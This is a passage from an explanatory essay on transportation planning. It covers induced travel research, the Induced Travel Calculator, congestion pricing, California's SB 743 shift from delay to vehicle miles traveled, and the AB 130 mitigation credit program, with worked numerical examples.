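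Like the homes at the urban edge, one San Francisco bicycle lane project passed because the road had spare capacity. The city planned to remove car lanes on the Great Highway and Point Lobos Avenue, near the ocean, to make room for bicycles. The San Francisco Planning Department's *Addendum to Environmental Impact Report* (2013) calculated that the average delay at the junction it studied would rise from 10.7 seconds to 11.5. The grade stayed at B, so there was no significant impact.

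The Planning Commission certified the final report on June 25, 2009. The next day the city's transportation agency approved 45 of the plan's 60 near-term projects and formally stated that their benefits outweighed the harm. The judge let some work start that November and ended the injunction on August 6, 2010, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Bike plan injunction is lifted* (2010).

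The plaintiffs appealed, arguing among other things that the report had not properly analysed the greenhouse gases from cars idling at the worsened junctions (Climate Case Chart, *Anderson v. City and County of San Francisco*). In January 2013 the Court of Appeal rejected their challenges to the report but found that the city had not adequately explained why it ruled out alternatives. The agency adopted new findings that May.

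The lawsuit held up most of the work for more than three years. SF Environment's *First Steps to Implement SF Bike Plan* reports that bicycling had risen 53% since 2006 even under the injunction. It might have risen faster with the new lanes, but the city's counts cannot show whether it would have.

### The case for a minimum grade

The delay that these rules try to prevent is real. In the infill example, 195 drivers already using the approach in the busiest quarter-hour would each wait about six seconds longer, nearly 20 minutes in total, and get nothing in return. People who chose to live at the urban edge pay for the fuel and give up the time for their extra miles, though others bear the pollution and the added traffic farther along the road. A council that answers to its existing residents may reasonably worry more about delay at the junction than about those extra miles.

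Many of those residents want the standards. *Transportation Concurrency Created a Mess for Florida and Sarasota County*, a 2025 guest column in SRQ Magazine, blames concurrency for the area's traffic and planning problems but reports frequent calls to bring it back. Barbour, Volker and Kaeppelin surveyed local planning directors in California for *Can We Align VMT and LOS Analysis and Mitigation?* (2024) and found that more than four-fifths of localities still used level of service when permitting projects, outside the state's environmental review. But people who would have lived in a building that a city rejected cannot vote there, and complaints about the local junction do not reflect their longer drives.

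Stroud defends Florida's older system partly because it was meant to make growth pay for itself. That is a good reason to charge newcomers for the traffic they add, but it does not require a minimum grade. A flat fee per trip, like Snohomish County's, would remove the penalty for arriving last, because the first and third developers would pay the same amount for the same 30 cars. However, it would still charge as much for a four-mile trip as for a ten-mile one.

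## How travellers respond when delay falls

A traffic impact study uses the same number of cars however long drivers have to wait. If the developer pays for another lane, the consultant recalculates the delay but not the number of cars. But drivers decide whether, when and where to drive partly by how long the trip takes, so a quicker road attracts more of them.

People noticed that new road space attracts more driving long before anyone measured the effect. Manville (2024), in *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited*, quotes a Los Angeles official who observed in 1928 that new and widened streets filled at once with cars that had mostly been sitting in garages.

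### Why a wider road fills up

Suppose a ten-mile commute on a freeway with four lanes in each direction takes 10 minutes when the road is empty. Crowding adds time in proportion to the traffic in each lane, and the 10,000 people who drive in the morning peak add 20 minutes, so the trip takes 30. The road agency then opens a fifth lane. If the same 10,000 people drove, each lane would carry a fifth less traffic, crowding would add 16 minutes, and the trip would take 26.

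At 26 minutes, though, the road starts to attract people who had been avoiding it. Suppose every minute saved attracts 625 more trips. Traffic then grows until the road carries 11,250 trips and each takes 28 minutes. It stops growing there because the two minutes still saved attract exactly 1,250 new trips, and those trips add enough delay to cancel the other two minutes. The road carries 12.5% more trips, but each driver saves only half as much time as in the first calculation.

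Economists call this resting point an equilibrium. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, write it as

P(Q) = C(R, Q) / Q

where *Q* is the distance people drive in a city, *R* is the amount of road, *C* is the total cost of all that driving, and *P(Q)* is what one more kilometre would be worth to a driver. The right-hand side is an average because drivers count their own time and fuel but ignore the seconds they add to everyone else's trip. A new lane lowers the average cost, and driving increases until the two sides match again.

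In 1962 the economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of where the extra cars come from. He argued that widening an expressway would not cure its rush-hour congestion, because drivers would converge on the faster road from other routes, times of day and modes of transport, such as trains. Downs called this "triple convergence". According to Manville, Downs thought a minority of drivers, the "explorers", would find the faster road first, while most, the "sheep", kept to their usual route. Satellite navigation may since have led many more drivers to behave like explorers.

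Downs was writing about speed, and rush-hour traffic can slow down again without any induced travel, which is the net extra driving that follows new capacity. For example, someone who used to leave at 6:30 to beat the traffic and now leaves at 8:00 drives the same number of miles. Total driving rises when a train passenger switches to a car, or when people choose more distant destinations. In the magazine ACCESS, the planning scholar Robert Cervero describes a shopper who replaces a two-mile trip to an expensive local shop with a ten-mile trip to Walmart. Over a decade or two, developers build homes farther out along the improved road, households move into them, and firms send more trucks. Drivers who switch from a parallel street to the freeway also free up space on that street, which other people then use.

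Gains in speed can fade quickly. Manville cites a study by Kim of roadworks in urban California, where speeds rose and then returned to their old level after about a year. Ossokina and colleagues found that the time savings from widening highways between Dutch cities lasted six years.

### What the elasticity means for congestion

Researchers usually measure induced travel by the percentage increase in driving for each 1% increase in lane miles, called an elasticity. If lane miles increase by 10%, the traffic in each lane is multiplied by 1.1^(elasticity − 1).

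| Elasticity | Total driving | Traffic per lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | falls 9.1% |
| 0.3 | rises 2.9% | falls 6.5% |
| 0.8 | rises 7.9% | falls 1.9% |
| 1.0 | rises 10% | unchanged |

At an elasticity of 1, the average lane ends up as full as before. On a road near capacity, even the small difference between 0.8 and 1 can matter. If the signal-controlled approach in the earlier worked example were exactly full, 2% less traffic would cut the average delay from about 57 seconds to 52, and 6.5% less would cut it to about 43. Those savings would persist, so the lasting relief from widening a road depends on whether the elasticity is 0.3, 0.8 or 1.

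### Roads and driving in 228 metropolitan areas

Places with more road have more driving, but it is hard to show that the roads caused it. When agencies build lanes because they expect traffic to grow, the traffic causes the road, and a simple comparison would exaggerate induced travel. Governments also build roads in struggling areas to create jobs, and there a simple comparison would understate induced travel.

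Duranton and Turner studied interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas, using data from 1983, 1993 and 2003. They first compared areas with one another, allowing for population, terrain, climate and how scattered development was, and found an elasticity of 0.86. They then looked at how each area changed from one decade to the next, which removes permanent local differences in how much people drive, and found an elasticity of 1.00.

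Their third method used *instruments*. An instrument is something that affects how much road an area has but has no other connection with how much people there drive today. Duranton and Turner found three on old maps, all too early to be a response to traffic in 1983: the routes of expeditions between 1835 and 1850, the railways of 1898, and a 1947 plan for the interstates. Explorers looked for easy ways across the country, and many later roads followed their routes. Railway companies abandoned many of their lines, which then became roads. The 1947 planners wanted to connect the main cities of their day, and the areas that got more planned highway were not growing faster at the time.

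An area that many explorers crossed in 1840 tends to have more interstate today, for reasons unrelated to modern commuting. If it also has more driving, the roads are the likely cause. This method gave 1.03, which Duranton and Turner consider their best estimate, with a margin of error of about 0.21.

The instruments are open to doubt. Bigger cities got more highway in the 1947 plan and also have more driving, so the method works only if the calculation properly adjusts for population. Used separately, the plan gave an elasticity of 1.10, the railways 1.03 and the expeditions 0.75, though the last estimate is imprecise. But the three main methods have different weaknesses and gave similar answers, so together they are better evidence than any one alone.

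The estimates with instruments were slightly higher than those from the simple comparison. Duranton and Turner infer that interstate lanes went, if anything, to areas with less demand for travel. A road agency may act as an optimizer junction by junction, adding lanes wherever delay is worst, but the country as a whole does not seem to have allocated its interstates that way.

New lanes also explain only a small part of the growth in traffic. Between 1983 and 2003 the average area's interstate lanes increased by about 12% and its interstate driving by about 105%. With an elasticity of 1, the new lanes account for about 12 of those 105 percentage points. Population, incomes and other factors account for the rest.

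Duranton and Turner also estimated where the extra driving came from after an increase in lanes.

| Source | Share of the extra interstate driving |
|---|---|
| Residents driving more | 9–39% |
| Trucks and other commercial traffic | 19–29% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Drivers switching from other roads | 0–10% |

The ranges are wide because the household survey did not record which roads people used. Ten percent more interstate led households to drive about 1% more in total. Residents account for 9% of the extra interstate traffic if they spread those miles evenly over all roads, and 39% if they drove them all on interstates. The low figures in the table add up to only a third of the increase, and the high ones to almost all of it. Some of the extra traffic also raises the local total but not the national one, because it comes from long-distance trucks that switch from another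 region's highways or families that move in and drive as much as they did before.

If bus service takes some drivers off a congested road, others should fill the space. Duranton and Turner found no evidence that areas with more buses had less interstate driving.

Later studies mostly agree. *Background on Induced Travel*, from the National Center for Sustainable Transportation (NCST) at the University of California, Davis, puts the usual elasticity for major roads at 0.7 to 1.0 over the long run, which it defines as 3 to 10 years. Estimates for expressways in Japan (1.24 to 1.34) and highways in Europe (1.21) are higher. The findings agree slightly less closely than some summaries suggest. Manville lists a study of 101 American urban areas by Graham and colleagues among those that found an elasticity of 1, but NCST reports its estimate as 0.77. Almost all the evidence is about large roads.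 In *Measuring Induced Travel Elasticities Associated with Local Roads from Trip Generation*, Noland (2025) knew of no earlier published research on local streets.

### Whether one elasticity fits every road

An average of 1 over 228 areas could hide large differences between them. According to Manville, *Metropolitan area heterogeneity and the impact of road infrastructure improvements on VMT* (Chang, Indra and Maiti, 2023) reanalysed the same regressions with a method that lets the response vary with how much driving a place already has. The elasticity was about 0.8 in the places with the most driving, such as Los Angeles, and as high as 1.45 elsewhere. However, this method is less precise and could not rule out an elasticity of 1 in the congested places. A separate exercise with a travel model gave only 0.3 for Los Angeles.

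Cervero objects on different grounds, arguing that a new lane attracts traffic only if it makes trips faster or otherwise better. A study should therefore trace the effect from lanes to speed and from speed to driving. Cervero did this for 24 freeway expansions in California between 1980 and 1994, and also counted building permits near each road. Doubling a road's capacity was associated with 80% more travel, but Cervero attributed half of that to growth in jobs and incomes, leaving an elasticity of 0.4. Cervero and Mark Hansen had earlier found the reverse effect, "induced investment", in which 10% growth in traffic was followed by about 3% growth in road capacity.

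Cervero's reasoning is sound, but the evidence for the 0.4 estimate is weaker than it looks. Manville points out that 19 of the 24 projects were in four counties and were segments of larger widenings, so the sample was effectively smaller than 24. Cervero also measured traffic only on the widened freeways and counted development only near them. He therefore did not count any extra driving on the streets that fed the freeways, or on the streets that other drivers had left for them.

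Chang and colleagues and Cervero both doubt that one number applies everywhere, but for opposing reasons. If new lanes attract traffic only by relieving congestion, the response should be strongest where roads are busiest, but Chang and colleagues' estimates were lowest there. This may be because a new road in a less crowded region mainly gives people access to land and destinations they could not easily reach before. The Japanese study found some support for this, since new routes accounted for more of the extra driving than lanes added to old ones.

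Research on rural roads has not yet settled the matter. In *Investigating the Ability to Assess VMT Impacts of Rural Capacity-Enhancing Projects*, Dion, Patire and colleagues (2026) compared state highway capacity and driving in California's counties from 1990 to 2024. They found no strong or stable induced-travel effect across rural counties, where changes in population and employment were important. They also warned that poor data on roads and traffic made the analysis less reliable, so the effect may be small or hard to detect. In *Review of the Rural Induced Demand Study*, Volker and Handy (2025) had rejected an earlier report's claim that the effect is much weaker in rural areas. They argued that research shows induced travel in both rural and urban areas, and that the report's case studies did not prove otherwise.

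Some critics doubt the older estimates because driving grew much more slowly after 2004. Manville replies that they confuse how much people drive with how strongly they respond to new lanes. Expensive petrol can reduce total driving while a new road still adds to it. *Re-Examining Induced Travel in California*, from the University of California's transportation institute (UC ITS), describes a Berkeley project that began in August 2025 from the premise that population and economic activity matter more than new roads. That premise is probably right for total driving, given the 12 points out of 105, but it is compatible with an elasticity of 1.

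Many of the lanes California agencies now want to build are high-occupancy toll (HOT) lanes, which carpools use free and solo drivers can enter for a toll that rises with demand. It is harder to say whether an elasticity of 1 suits these lanes than ordinary ones. In 2023 a Southern California planning agency put that question to a panel of experts chaired by Manville. The panel disagreed even about ordinary lanes, with the academics mostly accepting the figure and the practitioners mostly doubting it.

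Manville thinks 1 is probably right for both. Many drivers who pay to use a new HOT lane would otherwise have used the free lanes beside it. When they move over, other drivers fill the space they leave, as they would fill any new free lane. This is a good argument, but nobody has tested it by measuring how a new HOT lane changes driving across a region.

### The Induced Travel Calculator

California planners can apply these elasticities with an online tool, the Induced Travel Calculator. NCST gives its formula:

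% increase in lane miles × existing VMT × elasticity = induced VMT per year

The calculator uses an elasticity of 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other freeways and major roads. It applies the elasticity to existing lane miles and driving across the whole metropolitan area for interstates, and across the county for other roads. In Manville's example, 20 new lane miles of freeway in the Riverside–San Bernardino area add about 100 million vehicle miles a year, or 80 to 120 million given the calculator's rough margin of 20%.

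Rearranging the formula as new lane miles × existing VMT per lane mile × elasticity makes the large total for 20 lane miles easier to understand. With an elasticity of 1, the calculator assumes that each new lane mile will add as much driving as an average existing lane mile carries, which in the example is 5 million miles a year, or about 13,700 vehicles a day.

The 0.75 elasticity has less support than the 1.0. Duranton and Turner's instruments did not predict the amount of non-interstate road well enough to use, so their estimates for those roads come from simple comparisons. NCST also relies on Cervero and Hansen's estimate of 0.79, but Manville doubts the instruments behind it, which included air pollution and party politics. Caltrans' *Updated Estimates of Induced Travel Demand from Roadway Expansions* (2026) describes a project to check whether 0.75 holds in California. Caltrans also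 wants separate estimates for bridges and tunnels, and elasticities that exclude trucks. It was still using 1.0 and 0.75 in May 2026, and the project was due to finish on November 30.

NCST advises against using the calculator for lanes where everyone pays a toll, unless planners add further analysis. The calculator covers only California's 37 urbanized counties, so it does not apply the disputed elasticities to the most rural ones.

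### Forecasts that hold demand fixed

The usual alternative is a travel demand model, a simulation of a region's trips. The standard kind works in four steps. It estimates how many trips begin in each area, matches them with destinations, divides them among cars and other modes, and assigns each a route. When planners add a lane to the model, the last step produces shorter travel times.

When delay falls, the shorter travel times change how people travel, where they go and how many trips they make. Manville explains that many models now feed the shorter times back into the choice of mode, but fewer use them to update destinations or the number of trips. If a model updates only the choice of mode, a simulated shopper can switch from the bus to a car but can't choose a more distant shop. Models in which a faster road changes where people live and work are rare.

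In the freeway example, a model with fixed demand would forecast a saving of four minutes when drivers will get two. An agency that compares designs by forecast delay will then tend to overrate the one with the most capacity. (The simulators that train signal agents can have the same blind spot.)

Volker, Lee and Handy (2020), in *Induced Vehicle Travel in the Environmental Review Process*, compared the calculator's estimates for five highway expansions with those in the projects' environmental documents. They concluded that such documents often miss some induced travel, and so overstate congestion relief and understate environmental harm. Five projects are a small sample, and the size of the shortfall depends on the calculator's accuracy. The direction of the error is less disputed. Manville reports that even panel members who work with travel models acknowledged that the models tend to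 underestimate induced travel, and Cervero, who thinks other researchers overestimate it, complains that it gets little attention in large forecasting models.

Travel models can predict far less extra driving than the calculator does. Analysts using one predicted that 16 lane miles of toll lanes on Interstate 5 in Orange County would add 7.4 million vehicle miles a year, or less than half a million per lane mile. That is less than a tenth of the calculator's rate for Riverside–San Bernardino, and differences between the two places are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

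### Who gains from the extra trips

Induced travel has some value, since people make the new trips because they want to. Cervero argues that studies of induced travel show only that some of a highway's benefits erode, and that they leave out other benefits, such as higher productivity or the chance to live in a suburb. An agency should compare all of a highway's costs and benefits.

Economists measure the benefit to travellers as *consumer surplus*, the difference between what a trip is worth to someone and the time and money they spend on it. In the freeway example, each of the original 10,000 drivers saves two minutes, or about 333 hours in total. The new drivers gain less. Someone who almost chose to drive when the trip took 30 minutes gains nearly two minutes, while someone who wouldn't drive if it took any longer than 28 minutes gains almost nothing. The average gain for new drivers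 is one minute, or about 21 hours over 1,250 trips. If an hour is worth $20, the original drivers gain about $6,670 a morning and the new ones about $420.

The new trips also harm other people. The calculation already includes the delay they cause, because without them the original drivers would save four minutes. It does not include pollution, noise or crashes. If the new trips replace no other driving, they add 12,500 miles, and $420 spread over those miles is about 3.3 cents a mile. If the harm left out of the calculation is greater than that, society would be better off without the new trips. The extra lane could still be worthwhile if the original drivers gain enough to cover both this loss and the cost of building it.

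At an elasticity of 1, that gain may vanish as well. If each lane becomes as crowded as before, the original drivers save no time. In a working-paper version of their study, Duranton and Turner showed that, under a common assumption about the cost of driving, the extra trips are then also worth little more than they cost the people making them.

But travellers can benefit even if their drives get no faster. A commuter who can now leave at 8:00 instead of 6:30 can sleep an hour and a half longer, and a family may be able to reach a better job or a cheaper home. These are real gains in accessibility, although not every longer trip brings one. *Can We Build Our Way Out of Urban Traffic Congestion* (2020) takes the middle view that expanding highways improves access and so benefits a community, but is generally an inefficient way to reduce congestion.

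In two estimates, the measured benefits of road spending were less than half its cost. Manville cites Winston and Langer's estimate that a dollar of federal road spending reduced the cost of congestion by only 11 cents. Even on Dutch highways where speeds stayed higher for six years, the benefit to travellers covered only about 40% of the public cost.

### Charging for the road

Many economists favour charging drivers to use busy roads at busy times. Duranton and Turner conclude that if neither building more roads nor expanding public transport relieves congestion, pricing is the main tool left.

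In the freeway example, before the fifth lane opens, a driver spends 30 minutes on the road and adds a total of 20 minutes to other drivers' trips. A toll would give the driver a reason to consider those 20 minutes, which is otherwise missing. With the same assumptions about demand, the best toll for the four-lane road is about $4.30. It would reduce the number of trips from 10,000 to about 6,400 and the travel time to 23 minutes, five minutes less than on the widened road. Counting toll revenue as a benefit, the net gain is about 595 hours a morning, compared with 354 from the extra lane before subtracting construction costs.

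The calculation also shows why tolls are unpopular. A driver who stays on the road pays $4.30 to save about seven minutes, worth $2.40. People who stop driving lose too. The public benefits overall only if the government uses the revenue well, for example to cut other taxes or run better buses. The calculation also assumes that everyone values time equally, but a toll is hardest on people with little money who cannot change their hours.

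Charging drivers has reduced traffic in several cities. Manville reports that 30% fewer vehicles entered Milan's charging zone after the charge began, and that traffic into central Stockholm was about 20% lower in 2012 than in 2005. Charging for existing lanes also avoids the induced travel that new lanes bring. At the end of the panel's second session, its members agreed that letting California agencies charge for existing lanes would remove much of the dispute over high-occupancy toll (HOT) lanes. But federal rules make it difficult to put tolls on existing free lanes, and the legal route under state law is unclear.

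The effect of a charge also depends on who is exempt. In London, some travel shifted from private cars to taxis and motorbikes, which did not have to pay. When California let low-emission cars with one occupant use HOT lanes free, these cars soon congested the lanes. In 2017 the agency that runs the toll lanes in Los Angeles believed that up to a quarter of the supposed carpools using them were solo drivers who had set their transponders to travel free.

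## California's switch from delay to miles driven

Tolls on existing lanes remain legally difficult in California, but the state has changed how planners judge new buildings. In 2013 Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 743, which called for replacing level of service (LOS) in reviews under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). The new test had to promote lower greenhouse gas emissions, more ways of getting around and a mixture of land uses. Legislators also asked for "clean, efficient access to destinations", in findings quoted by the Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation.

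State officials chose vehicle miles traveled (VMT). Once new CEQA guidelines took effect at the end of 2018, a new building's effect on delay no longer counted as environmental harm. Agencies did not have to estimate VMT until July 1, 2020, so for about eighteen months the law required neither measure.

Agencies that add road capacity can still choose how to measure the effect. The *Technical Advisory on Evaluating Transportation Impacts in CEQA* (2018), which the same office published when it was called the Governor's Office of Planning and Research, recommends that they report the extra driving whichever measure they choose. It also lists changes that are unlikely to add much driving, including bicycle lanes, retimed signals and the removal of car lanes. If San Francisco reviewed its bicycle plan today, the 22 slower junctions would probably not count against it, though the slower buses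 still might.

### Estimating miles per person

For housing, a planner estimates the miles residents will drive on an average day and divides by the number of residents. For offices, the planner does the same with workers. Trip lengths usually come from a travel survey or a regional travel model.

The planner must also decide which trips to count. Suppose someone drives 5 miles to work, 3 miles from work to a supermarket and 4 miles home. Counting only trips that start or end at home gives 9 miles, while counting the whole tour gives 12. The state prefers tours but accepts either, as long as the planner uses the same method for the project and for the average. It also advises planners to count the full length of trips that cross a city boundary. The old rules in Los Angeles could leave much of a long commute out of the study.

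A housing project may have a significant impact if its residents would drive more than 85% of the current average for the city or region. The 15% reduction comes from climate policy. State air regulators had estimated that meeting California's targets for 2030 and 2050 would require each person to drive about 16.8% less in cars and light trucks, or about 14.3% less counting all vehicles. The planning office also judged that developers could achieve 15% in many kinds of place. Local agencies may set other limits if they have evidence for them, but *SB 743 Implementation by Local Governments for Land Use Projects* found that most agencies that had adopted a limit stayed close to the state's advice.

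The planning office acknowledged that new development alone would not meet the targets. If a region's population grows by 10% and every newcomer drives 15% less than the current average, driving per person falls by only 1.4%, and total driving rises by 8.5%.

The limit for shops looks stricter, because any net increase in total driving exceeds it. Counting only the net change deals with Millard-Ball's objection about diverted trips and lets a new supermarket pass if it opens closer to its customers' homes.

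Many projects can skip the calculation. The state suggests that agencies presume a low impact for projects that generate fewer than 110 trips a day, housing and offices in areas where people already drive little, fully affordable housing on infill sites, and most projects within half a mile of a major transit stop. An agency should not rely on the transit rule if, for example, the developer plans more parking than the city requires or would replace affordable homes with fewer, expensive ones. In the second case, the new residents might drive little while the people they displaced move somewhere that requires more driving.

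### The infill verdict reverses

In the earlier comparison of 100 town-centre flats with 100 homes at the urban edge, the flats failed because they lowered a busy junction's grade from D to E. Suppose each development houses 250 people and the regional average is 15 miles per resident a day, which makes the limit 12.75 miles.

| | Flats in the centre | Homes at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Total driving, miles per day | 2,400 | 6,000 |
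| Driving per resident, miles per day | 9.6 | 24 |
| State test (12.75 miles or less) | Pass | Fail |
| Local test (grade D or better) | Fail | Pass |

The developer at the edge of the city would have to cut residents' driving by 47% to pass the state test. One planning director told Barbour and colleagues that downtown projects now skip the analysis while projects at the edge have significant impacts, and that the opposite was true under level of service, the earlier measure of delay.

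The table has two tests because Senate Bill 743 let cities keep minimum grades for traffic delay in their own plans and permits. In cities that have kept them, the developer of the flats must still remedy the delay at the junction. The developer has gained some protection in court, because opponents can no longer use that delay to challenge the environmental review.

### What planning directors reported

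Most places have kept the old test outside CEQA. The figure was 83% in a spring 2024 survey by Barbour and colleagues, who invited the planning directors of all 539 California cities and counties and received 94 replies. While 15% of the directors said their LOS studies now covered fewer junctions or stretches of road, 79% had not relaxed the standards themselves, and 76% had no plans to.

When Barbour and colleagues asked whether measures to reduce delay ever conflicted with measures to reduce driving, 60% of respondents said no. Bicycle and walking routes, mixed-use buildings and looser parking requirements can help with both. The other 40% saw conflicts, and about a fifth of that group had found them very difficult to resolve. Several mentioned wider roads, which can induce more travel. A rural planner in the foothills wrote that new roads were needed there to fix failing grades, but that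 the county had no transit and few places where cycling or walking paths made sense.

The cost of meeting both tests, compared with meeting LOS alone before the change, varied widely.

| Combined cost now | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 6 | 9% |
| Slightly lower | 4 | 6% |
| About the same | 12 | 18% |
| Slightly higher | 26 | 40% |
| Much higher | 17 | 26% |

Remedies usually affect costs more than the study of miles driven does. Of the directors who compared miles studies with delay studies, 64% said that a miles study cost the same or less. The state planning office says that measuring vehicle miles traveled saves 80% of the time and cost of the analysis, but one consultant quoted by Barbour and colleagues charged about 20% less. About a third of the directors who answered said that remedies had become much cheaper, and about a fifth said that they had become much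 more expensive.

Planning directors know which studies their own offices require, so the 83% is probably accurate for the places that replied. The cost figures are weaker because developers pay most of these costs and only 65 directors answered the question. The 26% who reported much higher costs are 17 people. A random sample of 65 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, but these directors chose whether to reply, and the cities that replied were on average more than twice as populous as the others.

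A director may also report "no conflict" because the office serves a dense city, where nearly every project may pass the state test automatically and the two remedies never have to be reconciled. A survey of offices cannot show whether people drove less or whether developers built in different places. More than half the directors did not expect the location of projects with significant impacts to change much. Some said land prices, zoning and buyers' preference for detached houses mattered more to developers than CEQA.

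### Miles driven as a proxy

VMT corrects the bias against infill, but it is also a proxy. A family's driving falls by the same amount whether a good school opens nearby or the parents give up on a distant one and settle for a worse school close to home. An agency that simply minimized miles would have no reason to prefer the first outcome.

VMT also counts a mile driven by an electric car the same as a mile driven by a petrol pickup. Agencies can leave out heavy trucks, because the state's definition covers only cars and light trucks. If 100 heavy trucks a day each drive 50 miles from a new warehouse, an agency can omit those 5,000 miles from its finding on transportation, though it still has to study the air pollution separately.

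In *Why Affordable Housing Doesn't Offset Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2026), an opinion piece in Streetsblog California, the environmental planner Sean Noonan argues that the state should update its thresholds as more people drive zero-emission cars. The planning office defends its approach by arguing that every mile also brings a risk of crashes and some particles from tyres and brakes. Those are good reasons to keep measuring miles, but the 15% threshold comes from greenhouse gas targets, so the case for that number weakens as cars become cleaner.

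Planners also cannot directly count the miles that a building causes. They need a survey, a travel model or a commercial data platform, and some of those platforms use proprietary methods that outsiders cannot fully inspect, as the consultancy Fehr & Peers' *Q&A* explains. Small errors matter near the limit. If residents of a 100-home project make the same 600 trips a day as before, an average trip of 5.2 miles gives 12.5 miles per resident, which passes, while an average of 5.4 miles gives 13.0, which fails. *SB 743 Implementation by Local Governments for Land Use Projects* found that most agencies paid little attention to how much people drove after a building opened, so few would discover such an error.

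The test is hardest to pass where people have no alternative to driving. One director in a rural county told Barbour and colleagues that at least 90% of the county was in a high-VMT zone. Another said that new offices were not exempt anywhere in town, even downtown. The planning office maintains that small towns typically generate little driving and that every region has places where projects can skip the analysis. People in compact towns may well drive less than people in scattered houses, but they still drive a lot if they work an hour away.

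An agency can approve a building that fails the test, as it could under the old rules. The extra cost and legal risk of failing now fall on remote places instead of congested ones, and some of those remote places are among the least able to bear them. Barbour and colleagues analysed several characteristics of cities together and found that poorer cities tended to report larger cost increases.

### Softening the limit

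A local agency can make the test easier by choosing a different average. Suppose people in a region drive an average of 15 miles a day, but those outside its cities average 22. A project whose residents would drive 18 miles exceeds the regional limit of 12.75, but it passes if the agency compares it only with areas outside the cities, where the limit would be 18.7. The state planning office warns against such comparisons because they can produce a limit that no longer matches the climate targets used to justify it.

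San Diego County, which governs the land outside that region's cities, used exemptions instead. It presumed that a project would have no significant effect if it was in an area the county had designated as infill or if it generated fewer than 110 trips a day. In 2025 a state appeal court ruled against both thresholds because the county lacked substantial evidence that such projects would normally have little effect on driving.

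The 110 figure came from the state's advice, but copying it was not enough. State planners had based it on an existing CEQA exemption for small additions to buildings. An office extension of the largest exempt size, 10,000 square feet, generates at least 110 trips a day. The figure therefore reflects a project's size and ignores the length of the trips. Eighteen homes at the urban edge, with six trips each, would generate 108 trips a day and pass, although their residents would drive 1,080 miles a day. Exemptions save small builders a costly study, but the miles add up if an agency approves many such projects.

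### Paying for miles elsewhere

Developers whose projects fail the miles-driven test can try to reduce driving through measures on the site, such as bus passes for residents, but this may achieve little in remote places. Assembly Bill 130, which became law in 2025, also lets them pay into a state fund that helps finance affordable housing and count the driving that this housing is supposed to prevent.

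The state issued final guidance for its VMT mitigation program on June 30, 2026. For now the housing department is focusing on projects that receive public money, which excludes most private developers, according to the law firm Allen Matkins' *Final Guidance Issued for AB 130 Statewide VMT Mitigation Program* (2026). The local agency also has to opt in, and another law firm doubts that enough agencies will do so for the program to achieve much (CEQA Developments, *AB 130's Statewide VMT Mitigation Program*, 2026).

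Each credit represents one mile less driving a day. The April draft of the Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation's *AB 130 Statewide Vehicle Miles Traveled (VMT) Mitigation Program Guidance* (2026) explains how to calculate the credits, and Allen Matkins reports that the final version largely keeps that framework. The calculation compares an affordable home with a market-rate one:

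miles saved per day = 6.74Lₘ − 4.81Lₐ(1 − p)

The numbers 6.74 and 4.81 are daily trips per home from the *Trip Generation Manual*. Lₘ is the average length of car trips to and from all homes in the region, and Lₐ is the average for a sample of affordable developments, both estimated from mobile phone data. The last term, p, is a small reduction for scarce parking, equal to 13.7% of the proportion by which parking supply falls short of 1.3 spaces per home.

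Suppose trips average 7 miles across the region and 6 miles from affordable homes, which have 0.65 parking spaces each. Then p is 6.85%. The market-rate home generates 47.2 miles of driving a day and the affordable one 26.9, a saving of 20.3 miles.

The price depends on the "gap", the last piece of funding an affordable development needs before it can go ahead. The state sets the gap at 15% of construction and other development costs. This was the median in a sample of 108 developments, whose gaps ranged from 5% to 50%. If a home costs $700,000 to develop, the gap is $105,000. Dividing that by 20.3 miles and adding the final guidance's 3% administrative charge gives about $5,300 per daily mile.

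In an official example, a 100-home project in Milpitas, near San Jose, exceeds its limit by 2.41 daily miles per resident, or 738 in total. At $4,891 per daily mile, the developer would pay about $3.6 million, or $36,000 per home. The developer would pay only once, while the affordable homes must stay affordable for 55 years.

### What could inflate the credits

The size of the credit depends mainly on what would have happened without the affordable home. Noonan argues that affordable housing does not replace market-rate housing, because the two have separate sources of money, so building more of it adds households and their driving. Replying to public comments, the Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation said that if nobody builds affordable housing on a site zoned for homes, the most likely alternative is market-rate housing there. Other commenters proposed comparing the new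 residents with lower-income households elsewhere in the region, because they thought the program mainly helps such households move.

With the same figures as before, the choice changes the credit greatly.

| What would exist without the affordable home | Miles per day without it | Miles saved |
|---|---|---|
| A market-rate home with 7-mile trips | 47.2 | 20.3 |
| A market-rate home with 6-mile trips | 40.4 | 13.6 |
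| The same household elsewhere, making 4.81 trips of 7 miles | 33.7 | 6.8 |
| No home and no household | 0 | −26.9 |

The state's reasoning supports the second row better than the first. A market-rate home on the same site would be just as close to shops and transit, so its residents' trips would probably be shorter than the regional average. The draft uses the regional average for that home anyway, so it counts some of the benefit of the location as a benefit of the program.

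The planning office objects to the third row because when a household moves, someone else usually takes its old home. That's true, but it doesn't justify a larger credit, because the new occupants drive too. If the saving is 6.8 miles, the Milpitas project would pay for 738 miles and prevent about 250. The fourth row is probably too pessimistic for a whole region, since many people who move into affordable housing already live nearby. But it could be right for a development that lets a household move in from outside the state.

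The state also gives full credit for partial funding. A project that pays 15% of the cost of a home can claim all the miles the home saves, which is fair only if the home would not be built without that last 15%. The housing department requires developers of affordable housing to show that they could not build without the money, and bars them from selling the same reduction to anyone else. But the rest of their funding often includes tax credits and grants in limited supply. If one development uses grants that would otherwise have gone to another, the program may change which homes are built and add fewer than it counts.

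An inflated credit would allow an unusual kind of reward hacking, in which a road agency offsets the extra driving its roads cause on paper while total driving rises. The state plans to compare the credits with observed driving and must revise its guidance at least every three years, but it can't observe how much a household would have driven if it had lived somewhere else.

At the end of 2026, the California Environmental Quality Act still required the traffic impact of new buildings to be measured by vehicle miles traveled, not delay. In November, voters had rejected Proposition 45, which would have streamlined environmental review but not restored level of service, the earlier measure based on delay. The state had not yet turned its guidance on the mitigation program into formal regulations.

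### Measuring access directly

Legislators asked in 2013 for efficient access to destinations, and vehicle miles traveled (VMT) measures access only indirectly. The state planning office argues that where people drive less, they can generally reach jobs and services more easily. That is often true in cities, but someone who cannot afford a car drives very little and may be able to reach few jobs or services.

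Planners can instead measure accessibility itself, using a formula from a 1959 article by the planner Walter Hansen:

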